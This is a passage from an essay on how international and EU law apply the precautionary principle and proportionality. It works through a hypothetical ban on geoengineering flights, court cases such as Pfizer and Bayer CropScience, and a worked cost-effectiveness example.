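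Denmark had a broader ban, allowing producers to add vitamins and minerals in only four situations, such as correcting a widespread deficiency (iodine in salt) or replacing what processing destroys (vitamin C in fruit juice). Denmark argued that large doses can do harm, that scientists could not yet say at what dose the danger begins, and that nobody can monitor people's total intake. It concluded that it could not rule out a danger to health. It also cited studies suggesting that vitamins A, D and B6 can be toxic even in relatively low doses.

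In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepted that governments have especially wide discretion over substances that are harmful only in excess, and that they need not wait until a risk is fully demonstrated. But because a ban is the most restrictive obstacle to trade, the court required a government imposing one to show a "real risk" based on the latest scientific data. The government cannot rely on "purely hypothetical considerations", a limit that the EU's lower court had also applied in *Pfizer* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed.

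Denmark lost because it treated all vitamins and minerals alike, regardless of the risk each posed. Studies of vitamin A could not justify keeping out a product that contained only vitamin C. The court required Denmark to assess each case, although Denmark said this was impossible in practice.

Both courts set out the same procedure. A government first identifies the possible harmful effects and then assesses the risk comprehensively, using the best and most recent science. If the results are still inconclusive, it may restrict the product, provided that real harm would be likely "should the risk materialise". That condition concerns how serious the harm would be, so the courts rely on the risk assessment and the rule against hypothetical risks to exclude far-fetched fears.

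The Netherlands lost a similar case in 2004. Dutch law required certain fortified foods to be safe and to meet a nutritional need. NutraIngredients' *European court tells Netherlands to open up on fortified foods* (2004) reported that the court considered the nutritional requirement, used alone, an obstacle to free trade.

A government that loses such a case can still ban products if it produces the required evidence. Denmark eased its law after the judgment but still prohibited many fortified products from companies such as Unilever Bestfoods and Kellogg's, according to New Hope Network's *Supplements blamed for Denmark's tough stance on fortified foods*.

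A tribunal outside Europe would not have to follow these rulings, which interpret European trade rules. Trouwborst also doubts that precaution in customary law covers food safety. But the rulings suggest that a state could better defend a ban on geoengineering flights if it assessed the danger before imposing the ban and did not treat a balloon carrying a kilogram of particles like a fleet of aircraft.

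### Why Hungary's fears did not excuse it

Norway and Denmark could rely on an exception for measures that protect health. Hungary had no comparable exception when it stopped work on the Danube dams in 1989, so it relied on necessity, a defence that can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation. The state must be protecting an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril" and have no other way to do so. It must not have contributed to the emergency, and the breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate Czechoslovakia, its treaty partner, even if the defence succeeded.

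The International Court of Justice agreed that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but it was not convinced there was a peril. Hungary feared that the project would spoil the groundwater and harm wildlife on the river plain. The court found that this damage would come slowly, if at all. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The court held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough.

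The threat to Budapest's drinking water looked more urgent, because one of the dams might have eroded the riverbed downstream. Hungary's defence failed here too, because Hungary could instead have regularly tipped gravel into the river or treated the water. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the court said the extra cost did not decide the matter.

The court accepted that a distant peril can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable. Uncertainty about whether the damage would happen was therefore a bigger problem for Hungary than the years before it might occur.

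A plea of necessity requires much stronger evidence than precaution does. Otherwise, states could escape a treaty whenever they had plausible grounds for worry. The state that banned geoengineering flights should therefore look first for a clause in its treaty that allows protective measures. Incomplete evidence might be enough under such a clause, but it probably would not be enough if the state admitted a breach and pleaded necessity.

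### Whether the evidence must be scientific

The European courts require scientific data, but Trouwborst argues that general international law does not. Trouwborst gives the example of a river where large numbers of dead fish appear days after a factory upstream begins to discharge waste. Nobody has studied the waste's effect on fish, and experts will need several weeks to find out whether it is the cause. The authorities order the factory to stop until they know more. Trouwborst considers this a legitimate precaution because the circumstances alone give good reason to suspect the factory.

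In another of Trouwborst's examples, a ship leaking chemicals after a storm asks to enter a port. Nobody knows how the chemicals affect the environment, but the port state has to let the ship in or send it away. Many texts require decisions to be based on the "best scientific information available". Trouwborst argues that a state can meet this requirement even when there is no such information, because the phrase requires using the best science there is but does not forbid deciding without any.

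Other lawyers want more evidence. The International Law Association, a private body of legal experts, declared in 2002 that precautionary measures should rest on "up-to-date and independent scientific judgment". One writer whom Trouwborst cites would require a broad scientific consensus that there is some hard evidence. The European Commission takes an intermediate position, asking for a scientific assessment where feasible but accepting that a government cannot always complete one.

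Trouwborst's factory example is convincing partly because the harm has already begun. The authorities know something is killing fish and only have to guess at the cause. They also order a short moratorium that ends when the test results come in. If they closed the factory permanently without running the tests, their case would be much weaker.

Geoengineering has no such visible clue because nobody has deployed it. The evidence has to come from climate models, laboratory work or volcanic eruptions that put similar particles into the upper atmosphere, all of which is scientific evidence, even if incomplete. Trouwborst's argument therefore helps most with activities already under way, and much less with an untried technology or an AI capability that no system has yet shown.

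### What the asteroid risk would have justified

Evidence of a threat can be good even when its probability is tiny, as with the asteroid strike that the United States Congress authorised NASA to study. Trouwborst places this threat at the very top of his diagram, close to the left edge but within the area where precaution applies, because scientists have no doubt that asteroids strike the Earth. Trouwborst quotes one author as saying that we know a strike will happen but not when.

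A rough calculation shows why it is hard to choose a response. Suppose an asteroid large enough to kill everyone strikes once in 100 million years on average, and eight billion people are alive. That is an average of 80 deaths a year, which would justify only modest spending. But this average leaves out all later generations and the millions of other species that would die, and someone who counts those losses would spend far more.

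Congress could have justified more than studies of the asteroid threat. It reasoned that it was prudent to assess the threat and "prepare to deal with it". In 1995 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, wrote that failing to prevent an avoidable strike would be "the greatest abdication in all of human history". Telescopes and deflection plans cost money but restrict almost nobody, so a government could easily defend them as proportionate.

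An order that every household build a shelter would have been much harder to defend, because the burden would have been enormous and astronomers could first check whether any large asteroid was heading for the Earth. If they found none, the likelihood of a strike would fall and the order would lose its basis. If they found one that would hit in 40 years, almost any effective measure would become proportionate. The strike might even count as imminent under the ICJ's reasoning in the Danube case, because it would be certain and inevitable unless someone deflected the asteroid.

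Studying a danger before acting works well for asteroids because looking for one does not make it more likely to strike. But if only full-scale spraying could show whether geoengineering disrupts the monsoon, a government would have to risk that disruption to find out. It would then have a better case for restricting spraying flights on incomplete evidence.

### Whether enormous stakes can make up for missing evidence

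One objection to the asteroid example is that it sets no limit on precaution. If the response depends on the gravity of the harm multiplied by its likelihood, a grave enough harm can justify action however unlikely it is. Someone could demand a ban on geoengineering by claiming that it has one chance in a trillion of boiling the oceans. Someone else could oppose the ban by claiming that it has the same chance of ending all life, because it would remove the only defence against some unknown disaster. Garnett and Parsons report a similar complaint from critics, who say that precaution makes people focus on worst cases and neglect benefits.

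Trouwborst answers that a threat must reach a minimum likelihood before anyone multiplies its likelihood by its severity. Imagining a worse harm does not help a threat reach that minimum, because it does not make the threat more likely. Trouwborst contrasts the asteroid with a fanciful "goat's milk apocalypse", which does not qualify however many people it would kill. Some scholars call this minimum an "epistemic threshold", meaning the evidence someone must have before it makes sense to claim that there is a risk.

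This answer works only if the threshold measures evidence rather than probability. Trouwborst labels the axis with percentages, but the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike in any given year is so small that almost any minimum percentage would exclude it. The asteroid meets an evidence threshold because scientists know how strikes happen and that they have happened before, whereas nobody can explain how the flights would make the oceans boil. A tribunal should therefore examine the evidence for a feared outcome before it considers the outcome's probability.

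If the evidence is very thin but more than a mere hypothesis, Trouwborst leaves it largely to the government to decide whether its concern is reasonable. A government that fears an enormous disaster may accept weaker evidence than it otherwise would, so the size of the feared harm can still affect how much evidence is needed, although the two thresholds are supposed to be separate.

Garnett and Parsons examined 15 European Union laws and judicial decisions and found no clear standard for how much uncertainty or how great a hazard justifies precaution. The courts were more consistent than the legislators in requiring plausible evidence. A study of 15 selected cases cannot show how often legislators act on weak evidence, but this one suggests that the threshold is firmer when a court enforces it. A company challenging a ban on geoengineering flights would therefore do better to attack the evidence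 that the flights could disrupt the monsoon than to argue that the disruption would be tolerable.

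## What "cost-effective" requires of a measure

A state with enough evidence to restrict geoengineering flights must still choose a measure. A company that cannot refute the evidence may argue that a permanent ban is not "cost-effective" under Principle 15, because licensed trials would have cost much less.

A measure is cost-effective if it reaches a chosen level of protection at the least cost. People often confuse this with cost-benefit analysis, which is used to judge whether what a measure achieves is worth its cost. A family that has decided on a car with the top safety rating makes a cost-effective choice if it buys the cheapest car with that rating. In a cost-benefit analysis, the family would also consider whether the top rating was worth the extra money. A ban on the flights could pass either test and fail the other.

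### Whether the law requires cost-effectiveness

In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS noted that the second sentence of Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures. The chamber did not define the term. But the seabed regulations make Principle 15 binding on states that sponsor mining companies, so a sponsoring state could argue that the regulations do not oblige it to adopt a wasteful measure.

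Trouwborst found that general international law does not require precautionary measures to be cost-effective "in the traditional, strictly economic sense", and gave traditional cost-benefit analysis no role in choosing them. Proportionality still rules out measures that are stricter than the risk warrants.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The chamber was interpreting regulations that incorporate the wording of Principle 15 by referring to it, while Trouwborst was describing the rule that binds states when no such text applies. When the chamber turned to the general duty of due diligence, it required "all appropriate measures" and did not repeat "cost-effective". A state therefore has to address the phrase if it relies on Principle 15, but may not have to if it relies on due diligence.

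Even where "cost-effective" applies, Principle 15 leaves open whose costs count. A ban on flights costs the government almost nothing to announce, but it could put the company out of business. If only public spending counted, bans would usually look cheap, and licensing, which needs inspectors, would look expensive. Necessity, the second step of proportionality review, avoids this problem because it compares how much measures restrict people.

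*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes the version of precaution in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, under which climate policies should be cost-effective in order to bring "global benefits at the lowest possible cost". This wording supports the definition of cost-effectiveness as the least cost for a given result. It also suggests that costs should be counted broadly, since a state that looks only at its own budget cannot know whether it is securing global benefits cheaply. But the convention uses "should", and the provision covers only climate measures, so it is only indirect evidence of what Principle 15 means.

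### One drought and three measures

Geistfeld (2001) points out in *Implementing the Precautionary Principle* that "cost-effective" requires a regulator to reach an environmental objective at the lowest cost but does not determine which objective to choose.

Suppose geoengineering flights could cause a drought that would do 10,000 units of damage. The state can monitor the flights, license them or ban them. The table shows what each measure costs everyone concerned and how far it cuts the risk. The last two columns show the net benefit, which is the expected damage the measure prevents minus its cost.

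| Measure | Cost | Cut in risk | Net benefit if the drought has a 1% chance | Net benefit if the drought has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 5 | 40% | 35 | 395 |
| Licensing | 20 | 80% | 60 | 780 |
| Ban | 100 | 95% | −5 | 850 |

If the state has decided to cut the risk by 80 per cent, both licensing and the ban would be enough, and licensing is cost-effective because it is cheaper. For targets from 81 to 95 per cent, only the ban is enough, so raising the target from 80 to 81 per cent makes the required measure five times as expensive. None of the three measures would achieve 96 per cent.

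Cost-benefit analysis also needs the probability of the drought. At 1 per cent, the expected damage is 100 units. Licensing prevents 80 of these at a cost of 20, for a net benefit of 60. The ban prevents 95 but costs 100, which is slightly worse than taking no measure. Compared with licensing, the ban prevents a further 15 per cent of the expected damage for a further 80 units. This is worthwhile only if the expected damage exceeds about 533 units, which requires the probability of drought to be above about 5.3 per cent.

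The choice of protection level therefore largely determines the result of a cost-effectiveness test. A state that insists on a 95 per cent cut has in effect chosen the ban before comparing costs. If the company complains that the ban is too expensive, it is really objecting to the level of protection.

That objection is hard to sustain, because the law largely lets governments decide how much risk to accept. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which explains how the Commission intends to use precaution, calls the judgment of how much risk is acceptable "eminently political". But it also says that measures "must not aim at zero risk" and should be comparable to those already in force in similar areas. A state that accepts an 80 per cent cut in the risk from crop-spraying aircraft would have to explain why it demands 95 per cent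 from geoengineering. Norway struggled to justify a similar inconsistency when it allowed added iron in cheese but not in cornflakes.

### What belongs in a cost-benefit analysis

The European Commission asks for more than cost-effectiveness. Decision-makers should compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting and of not acting, including the overall cost to the European Community (now the European Union), and a measure must bring an overall advantage. The Commission's Communication is only guidance and cannot change EU law, but in 2018 an EU court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil partly because the Commission itself had not carried out this kind of examination.

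The comparison should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. It should also cover things that are hard to price, such as whether the public would accept each option. Society may be willing to pay more to protect something it values highly, and the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

In the example, at a probability of 1 per cent, giving extra weight to health would make the ban's net benefit higher than licensing's only if the state multiplied the drought damage by more than five. If the state counted the damage double because people would fall ill, the ban would have a net benefit of 90 and licensing would have 140, because licensing also prevents most of the illness.

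Sunstein, an American law professor and one of the best-known critics of precaution, considers the Communication generally sensible but objects to putting health first, because a very small improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense and large expenses can themselves damage health. Zander (2010), who compared the regulation of pesticides and mobile phone masts in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, wants stronger requirements than the Commission's. Zander accepts precaution only if regulators must also assess the risk, compare costs with benefits, and examine any new risks their measures create.

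This is the opposite of Trouwborst's view, and the dispute remains open. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reported that experts and institutions disagreed about whether to use cost-benefit analysis or some other method to decide when precaution applies. Most experts did agree that the principle does not call for any specific measure, such as a ban.

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, which scientists often cannot supply when precaution is at issue, but sometimes a rough range is enough. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis, which tests whether the answer would change anywhere within the range. If the chance of drought is between 1 and 5 per cent, licensing has the highest net benefit throughout, so the state does not need the exact figure. If the range is 1 to 40 per cent, licensing is best at the lower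 end and the ban at the upper end, and the method cannot show which is better.

Geistfeld's test for precautionary measures favours the people at risk. Economists set the cost of a danger at the smallest payment people would accept to face it. Nobody would accept any sum for certain death, but many people take slightly more dangerous jobs for higher wages. A measure passes the cost-benefit test if it costs less than this payment. But regulators only calculate the payment, and the people who face the danger usually don't receive it.

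Geistfeld argues that precaution can partly make up for this unfairness by giving those people the benefit of the scientific doubt. Suppose most climate scientists estimate the chance of a drought at 1 per cent, while one respectable model gives 10 per cent and another gives zero. Farmers who depend on the monsoon would want the state to assume 10 per cent. If that estimate has a reasonable scientific basis, Geistfeld would let the state use it and then compare costs and benefits in the normal way. The comparison would then favour the ban by 850 to 780.

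Cost-benefit analysis therefore does not always weigh against bans. But under Geistfeld's rule, the result depends heavily on which estimate of the risk counts as reasonable. The company would have to challenge the 10 per cent model, so the dispute would again be about the quality of the evidence.

### "According to their capabilities"

ITLOS's seabed chamber concluded that the words "according to their capabilities" may make precaution stricter for developed states than for developing ones, but it called this distinction "broad and imprecise". The standard in a particular case depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. A wealthy state with no atmospheric scientists might therefore have to do less about geoengineering than a poorer one with a strong research institute.

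The phrase does not weaken every environmental duty. Some of the seabed regulations also require sponsoring states to apply "best environmental practices", and the chamber held that the reference to capabilities does not apply to this obligation. A poor state that sponsors a mining company under those regulations may have some leeway in how it responds to uncertain dangers, but it must meet the same standard of best environmental practices as a rich state.

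Limited capabilities can also change which measure is cost-effective. In the example, licensing cuts the risk by 80 per cent only if the state can inspect aircraft and measure what they release. Suppose licensing would cut the risk by only 30 per cent in a small state with no inspectors. If the state still wants an 80 per cent cut, the ban is the cheapest way to achieve it. The words "according to their capabilities" reduce what a state must do but do not forbid it to do more, so a state with few experts may find a ban easier to defend than a rich state would.

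The company could reply that the small state should have borrowed inspectors from abroad. The reply is stronger if another country or an international body has offered inspectors at a reasonable price. The small state could then license effectively, and its lack of inspectors would no longer justify the ban.

### The risks that precautions create

The example so far assumes that a ban costs money but creates no danger of its own. Sunstein argues that this assumption is usually false and hides a basic flaw in strong versions of precaution. He means versions that call for strict regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

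A strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid geoengineering flights because they might disrupt the monsoon. But it would also forbid banning them, because a ban might leave the world without a way to slow dangerous warming, which could also disrupt the monsoon. Licensing the flights would fail too, because it would leave some of both risks, and so would doing nothing, because the flights would then go ahead unregulated. Sunstein concludes that the principle, taken seriously, is "literally paralyzing".

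The objection does not apply to Principle 15 as written. Sunstein approves of Principle 15 and counts it among the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which only stop governments from demanding certainty before they act. His objection is aimed at something closer to Stewart's prohibition version. A state is open to it if it claims that precaution required its ban and considers only the risks of flying.

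Sunstein thinks people overlook the risks of precautions for psychological reasons. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and neglect the harm it might prevent. Many also believe that nature is essentially benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. Someone who thinks this way will worry more about a drought caused by aircraft than about an equally bad one the aircraft could have prevented.

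The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives examples from energy policy. Hydroelectric dams once looked like a clean source of power that also controlled floods, until their damage to fish, marshes and river deltas became a major concern. The paper also reports that 409 nuclear reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, but only 194 joined the grid in the three decades after it. Opponents of nuclear power had invoked precaution because of accidents and long-lived waste. The OECD asks whether avoiding nuclear power is still the precautionary choice now that the dangers of climate change are better known.

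Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and the authorities could add iron acetate to it. Some scientists think this would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die regardless. The chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

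The worst outcome is −17 if the authorities add the chemical, because the lake may die anyway, and −12 if they do nothing. Under a rule that avoids the worst outcome, they should therefore leave the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. Under a rule that limits regret, they should add the chemical. Doing nothing when the chemical would have worked leaves them 7 points worse off than they could have been, while adding it needlessly leaves them only 5 points worse off.

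The law partly addresses such trade-offs. Under Trouwborst's account of the customary rule, a precautionary measure must not replace one risk with another of equal or greater size. This excludes a ban that is more dangerous than the flights. But applying the rule requires comparing the two risks, which is difficult when both are uncertain.

### Steel's two conditions

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by building limits into the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his consistency condition requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. His efficiency condition then requires the decision-maker to choose the least costly of the remaining precautions.

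To apply the principle, a state first chooses a safety target and treats any failure to meet it as the harm to avoid. It then decides how much evidence of harm should trigger a precaution. Steel wants this threshold to be as low as possible without the principle ruling out the very precaution it recommends.

Suppose the state wants to avoid severe droughts and acts on any danger that appears in at least one climate model. One model shows that the flights could cause a drought, and several show that unchecked warming could. The state then has reason to reject both the flights and a ban that leaves the warming unchecked. On Steel's view, it should require more evidence of danger before acting, until the conflict disappears.

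Raising the threshold removes the paralysis, but it may not justify the ban. If the evidence about warming is stronger than the evidence about the flights, a higher threshold will exclude the danger from the flights before it excludes the danger from warming. The state would do better to combine its ban with another way of limiting warming, such as deep cuts in emissions. The combined policy might pass the consistency test, though it would cost much more than the ban alone.

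The earlier figures show how a side effect can disqualify a ban. Suppose the chance of drought is 1 per cent, and a ban would cut it to 0.05 per cent. But the ban also has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing another disaster of the same size, because the world may one day need the technology and not have it. The total chance of disaster under the ban is then about 0.25 per cent, a reduction of 75 per cent rather than 95. If licensing creates no new danger, it is the only measure that still meets an 80 per cent target, and no measure meets a 95 per cent target. A state that sets a very high level of protection therefore cannot assume that a ban will reach it.

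Steel's efficiency condition is the same as cost-effectiveness, so whether a measure meets it again depends largely on the chosen safety target. The consistency condition also requires the state to check whether the measure itself would cause a failure to meet that target, which Principle 15 does not mention.

### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", a strong form of precaution limited to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

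Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three reasons for special treatment of catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe can be. Politicians may delay a precaution without good reason if its costs come now and its benefits much later. And ordinary risk, where probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

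The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly better. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner thinks maximin makes sense when there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they give up, the options they reject could have unacceptable results, and the threat is realistic.

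In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein doubts that regulators often care little about what they give up to avoid a worst case. Strict measures against the worst outcomes of climate change could raise energy prices and increase poverty. Eliminating the worst cases from artificial intelligence would mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and wealth. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by eliminating it.

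A government can often answer these questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, a government would ban it to avoid the possible loss. Sunstein would reject that result if society could easily bear the loss. Maximin would be much more attractive if the worst case were a matter of life and death and the possible gains were small.

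Nassim Taleb and colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, take a stricter view. They reserve precaution for threats of ruin, and for these they reject the ordinary weighing of good and bad outcomes. They argue that society should avoid any action that could lead to ruin, or change it so that ruin is no longer possible. This rule makes the choice clear if only one option could lead to ruin, but if both the flights and the ban could, Sunstein's original objection applies again.

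A state that relies on the catastrophe exception also has to show how its ban changes the worst case. If the three measures in the example reduce the size of the drought, the worst outcome, including the cost of the measures, is a loss of 10,000 units with no measure, 2,020 with licensing and 600 with the ban. The ban is then the best choice under maximin. But if the measures only make the drought less likely, the full drought remains possible under all of them, and the worst outcome is a loss of 10,100 units with the ban and 10,000 with no measure. A state applying maximin would then have to reject the ban, even though the ban makes the drought 95 per cent less likely.

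## How the European Union's courts review precautionary bans

European Union courts have produced the largest body of rulings that apply precaution and proportionality together. Garnett and Parsons searched the Union's legal database and found 109 judgments that mentioned the precautionary principle. The Union's treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, so judges can apply it without first deciding whether it is customary international law. The rulings do not bind tribunals elsewhere, but they deal in detail with the complaint that a milder measure would have been enough.

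If the Union itself banned geoengineering flights, the company would challenge the ban in the General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance. The loser could then appeal on points of law to the European Court of Justice.

### The steps before a ban

In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), a case about insecticides and bees, the General Court set out the procedure an EU institution must follow. As in the fortified food cases, the institution first identifies the possible harm and assesses the risk. It must leave the scientific part of the assessment to experts. For the flights, the experts would ask whether the particles can disrupt rainfall, how the effect grows with the dose, how much the aircraft would release and where, and how likely and severe a drought would be.

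The assessment must give the institution information reliable enough to understand what is at stake, but it does not have to settle these questions. Where data are missing, the European Commission's 2000 guidance allows experts to assume the worst case, though it acknowledges that combining such assumptions exaggerates the risk.

The institution then chooses a level of protection, which may depend on how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and how long it might take to appear. EU law requires a high level of protection, but not the highest technically possible.

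The institution then chooses a measure, which must be proportionate, non-discriminatory, transparent and consistent with similar measures. If several measures would be suitable, it must choose the least onerous. Precautionary measures are provisional, so the institution must review them as the science develops.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on whether the product is already on the market. A company that wants the Union to approve a new pesticide ingredient must show that it meets the safety criteria. This rule resembles Stewart's prohibition version of precaution. To withdraw an approval before it expires, the Commission must show that the ingredient no longer meets the criteria. It can do this with "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts, even if the science remains unsettled.

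### The "manifestly inappropriate" standard

When a company challenges a precautionary ban, the judges overturn the institution's view of complex facts only if the company's evidence makes that view implausible. They do not repeat the institution's work. In agricultural policy, which includes pesticides and animal feed, they find a measure disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective.

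In the bathing lake example, a judge carrying out a full review would decide whether weekly tests would protect swimmers as effectively as closing the lake. Under the "manifestly inappropriate" standard, even a judge who preferred the tests would uphold the closure unless it was plainly the wrong response.

The General Court gives two reasons for this restraint. The Commission has to make complex technical assessments, and the treaties give the Union's institutions political responsibility for agriculture. In return, the court imposes procedural duties on the institution, which must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, explain its decision, and base it on a scientific assessment that is as thorough as possible. The court regards expert advice as a safeguard against arbitrary measures.

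The courts give national governments less leeway than the Union when national bans obstruct trade within the single market. Denmark had to show a "real risk" to justify keeping out fortified foods, and the European Court of Justice examined whether Denmark's evidence covered each vitamin. A ban by the Union applies in every member state, so it does not divide the market in the same way. The geoengineering company would therefore probably have a better chance against one member state's ban on imported equipment than against a ban by the Union.

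### Pfizer's antibiotic

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Virginiamycin is closely related to some human medicines, including one that doctors hoped to use against infections resistant to vancomycin, often the last drug that worked. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would develop resistance to virginiamycin and pass it to bacteria in people, making the related medicines useless.

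Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998, and the Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition whether the ban was justified. The committee answered in July that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It did not think the evidence showed resistance passing from animals to people. A later Danish experiment found that resistance could pass between bacteria in the guts of live rats, but the committee did not change its view.

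The Council of the European Union, which consists of national ministers, banned the product anyway. It acted on a proposal from the Commission, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. On 17 December 1998 the Council withdrew permission to use virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives throughout the Union.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer objected before the Court of First Instance that the Council had overruled its own experts. The court held that the Council was free to do so because the experts' role was only advisory, and they had scientific authority but no democratic mandate. However, an institution that rejects its experts' conclusion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as their opinion.

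The court found that the Council had done this. The Council had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis, which accepted that resistance might spread, and on reports by international and national bodies that recommended ending or restricting this use of antibiotics. It was also entitled to give the rat experiment more weight than the committee had. The Council therefore disagreed with the committee mainly about whether the evidence was strong enough to act on, which is partly a political question.

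Pfizer also argued that the Council could have taken the milder course of waiting for the research already under way, or that the authorities could have tackled the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine, which it considered the more important cause of resistance. The court replied that the Council could withdraw the product provisionally and continue the research in the meantime. It also held that the Council could act on antibiotics in farming even though their use in human medicine contributed to the same problem.

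Pfizer's losses did not change the outcome either, because the court held that protecting public health can justify even substantial losses for a company. Farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, so the ban did not deprive them of anything essential. A review clause also required the Commission to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

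On the same day, the Court of First Instance decided *Alpharma v Council* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The Council had banned it without first asking the committee about the danger of resistance. The court upheld the ban but said that an institution may skip such a consultation only in exceptional circumstances, when it has other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

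*Precautionary Principle* welcomes the two judgments for leaving the institutions some discretion while reviewing their decisions closely enough to prevent abuse. The judges examined the science at length, but an institution may still reject its experts' conclusion and, in exceptional cases, act without their advice. This gives it a lot of freedom, as long as it can explain its decision in scientific terms.

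### Three insecticides and the bees

In the Bayer case, Bayer and Syngenta challenged almost every part of a ban on three neonicotinoids and proposed specific alternatives to it. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that a plant absorbs and carries through its tissues, and farmers often use them to coat seeds before sowing. Bayer sold imidacloprid and clothianidin, and Syngenta sold thiamethoxam.

The Union had tightened the conditions for using these insecticides in 2010, after misuse killed honeybee colonies. In March 2012 two studies in the journal *Science* suggested that even doses too small to kill bees could harm their colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess the risk. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to bees from several uses. Bees could be exposed through dust during sowing, residues in nectar and pollen, or guttation, the droplets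 that young plants exude. EFSA also listed many questions it lacked the data to answer.

In May 2013 the Commission prohibited most uses of the insecticides on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, as well as all amateur use. It still allowed professionals to use them in greenhouses and to spray most of the listed crops after flowering. Some environmental groups wanted a total ban, but the responsible commissioner had said this would be unjustified because EFSA had found some uses safe. Syngenta described the Commission's limited ban as "virtual blanket".

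The companies argued that the Commission should have chosen a milder measure. The table lists their main proposals and the court's reasons for letting the Commission reject them.

| Proposal | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| More monitoring of bees | Monitoring collects data about a risk but does not prevent it |
| Labels and instructions for use | Users may not follow them, and inspectors can hardly check |
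| Filters on sowing machines | Italian research found that some of the finest dust still escaped |
| Deflectors on sowing machines to control the dust | EFSA could not rule out significant exposure even with deflectors |
| Waiting for the missing data | Producing the data would take at least one or two years |

The filters and deflectors also dealt only with dust, so bees could still take in the insecticides through nectar, pollen and guttation.

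This is a test of necessity, but a lenient one for the Commission, which needed only good reason to doubt that the alternatives would protect bees well enough, not proof that they would fail. A 2007 ruling was even harder on lesser measures. The court held that before the Commission approves a substance with restrictions, it must establish "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the restrictions will make the substance acceptable. Reasonable doubt about safety is therefore enough to refuse approval. If the same rule applied to geoengineering, the company would find it very hard to argue for licensed trials.

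The court also let the Commission restrict uses that EFSA had not assessed. EFSA had studied treated seeds and granules, but the Commission also banned spraying leaves on many crops, reasoning that the insecticide would spread through the plant in a similar way. The Commission first argued that the chemical moves from the leaves into the pollen, relying on a single study of a different and less toxic neonicotinoid. Bayer answered with an unpublished review that two of its employees had written with the stated purpose of showing that the residues would be negligible. The court found that neither side had proved its point, but it accepted the Commission's second argument, that some of the spray lands on the soil and the roots absorb it.

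The ban on amateur use indoors had the weakest connection to bees, because they rarely feed there. Bayer argued that amateurs follow instructions, citing a survey in which, it said, some 80 per cent of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time. The judges checked the survey and found that the figure was 66 per cent. They thought that some buyers would use an indoor product in the garden, and that a complete ban was more certain to work than relying on each user's conscience. This reasoning could support a ban on almost any product that people might misuse, although the court also stressed how toxic these insecticides were.

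The companies and the Commission disagreed about how many bees would have to die before a colony was in danger. The Commission thought that losses above 3.5 per cent were not negligible. Bayer cited a draft threshold of 7 per cent, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees with a figure above 20 per cent. The court let the Commission act before scientists had settled the question.

The General Court dismissed both companies' claims, including Syngenta's demand for at least €367.9 million in compensation. Bayer appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021), which considered issues including the criteria for reviewing an approval and the ban on amateur use. According to PAN Europe's *European Court of Justice confirms 2013 restrictions on neonics* (2021), the Court of Justice upheld the General Court's judgment and confirmed that the Commission could impose such restrictions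 despite uncertainty. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, had taken part in the case on the Commission's side.

### Why most of the fipronil restrictions fell

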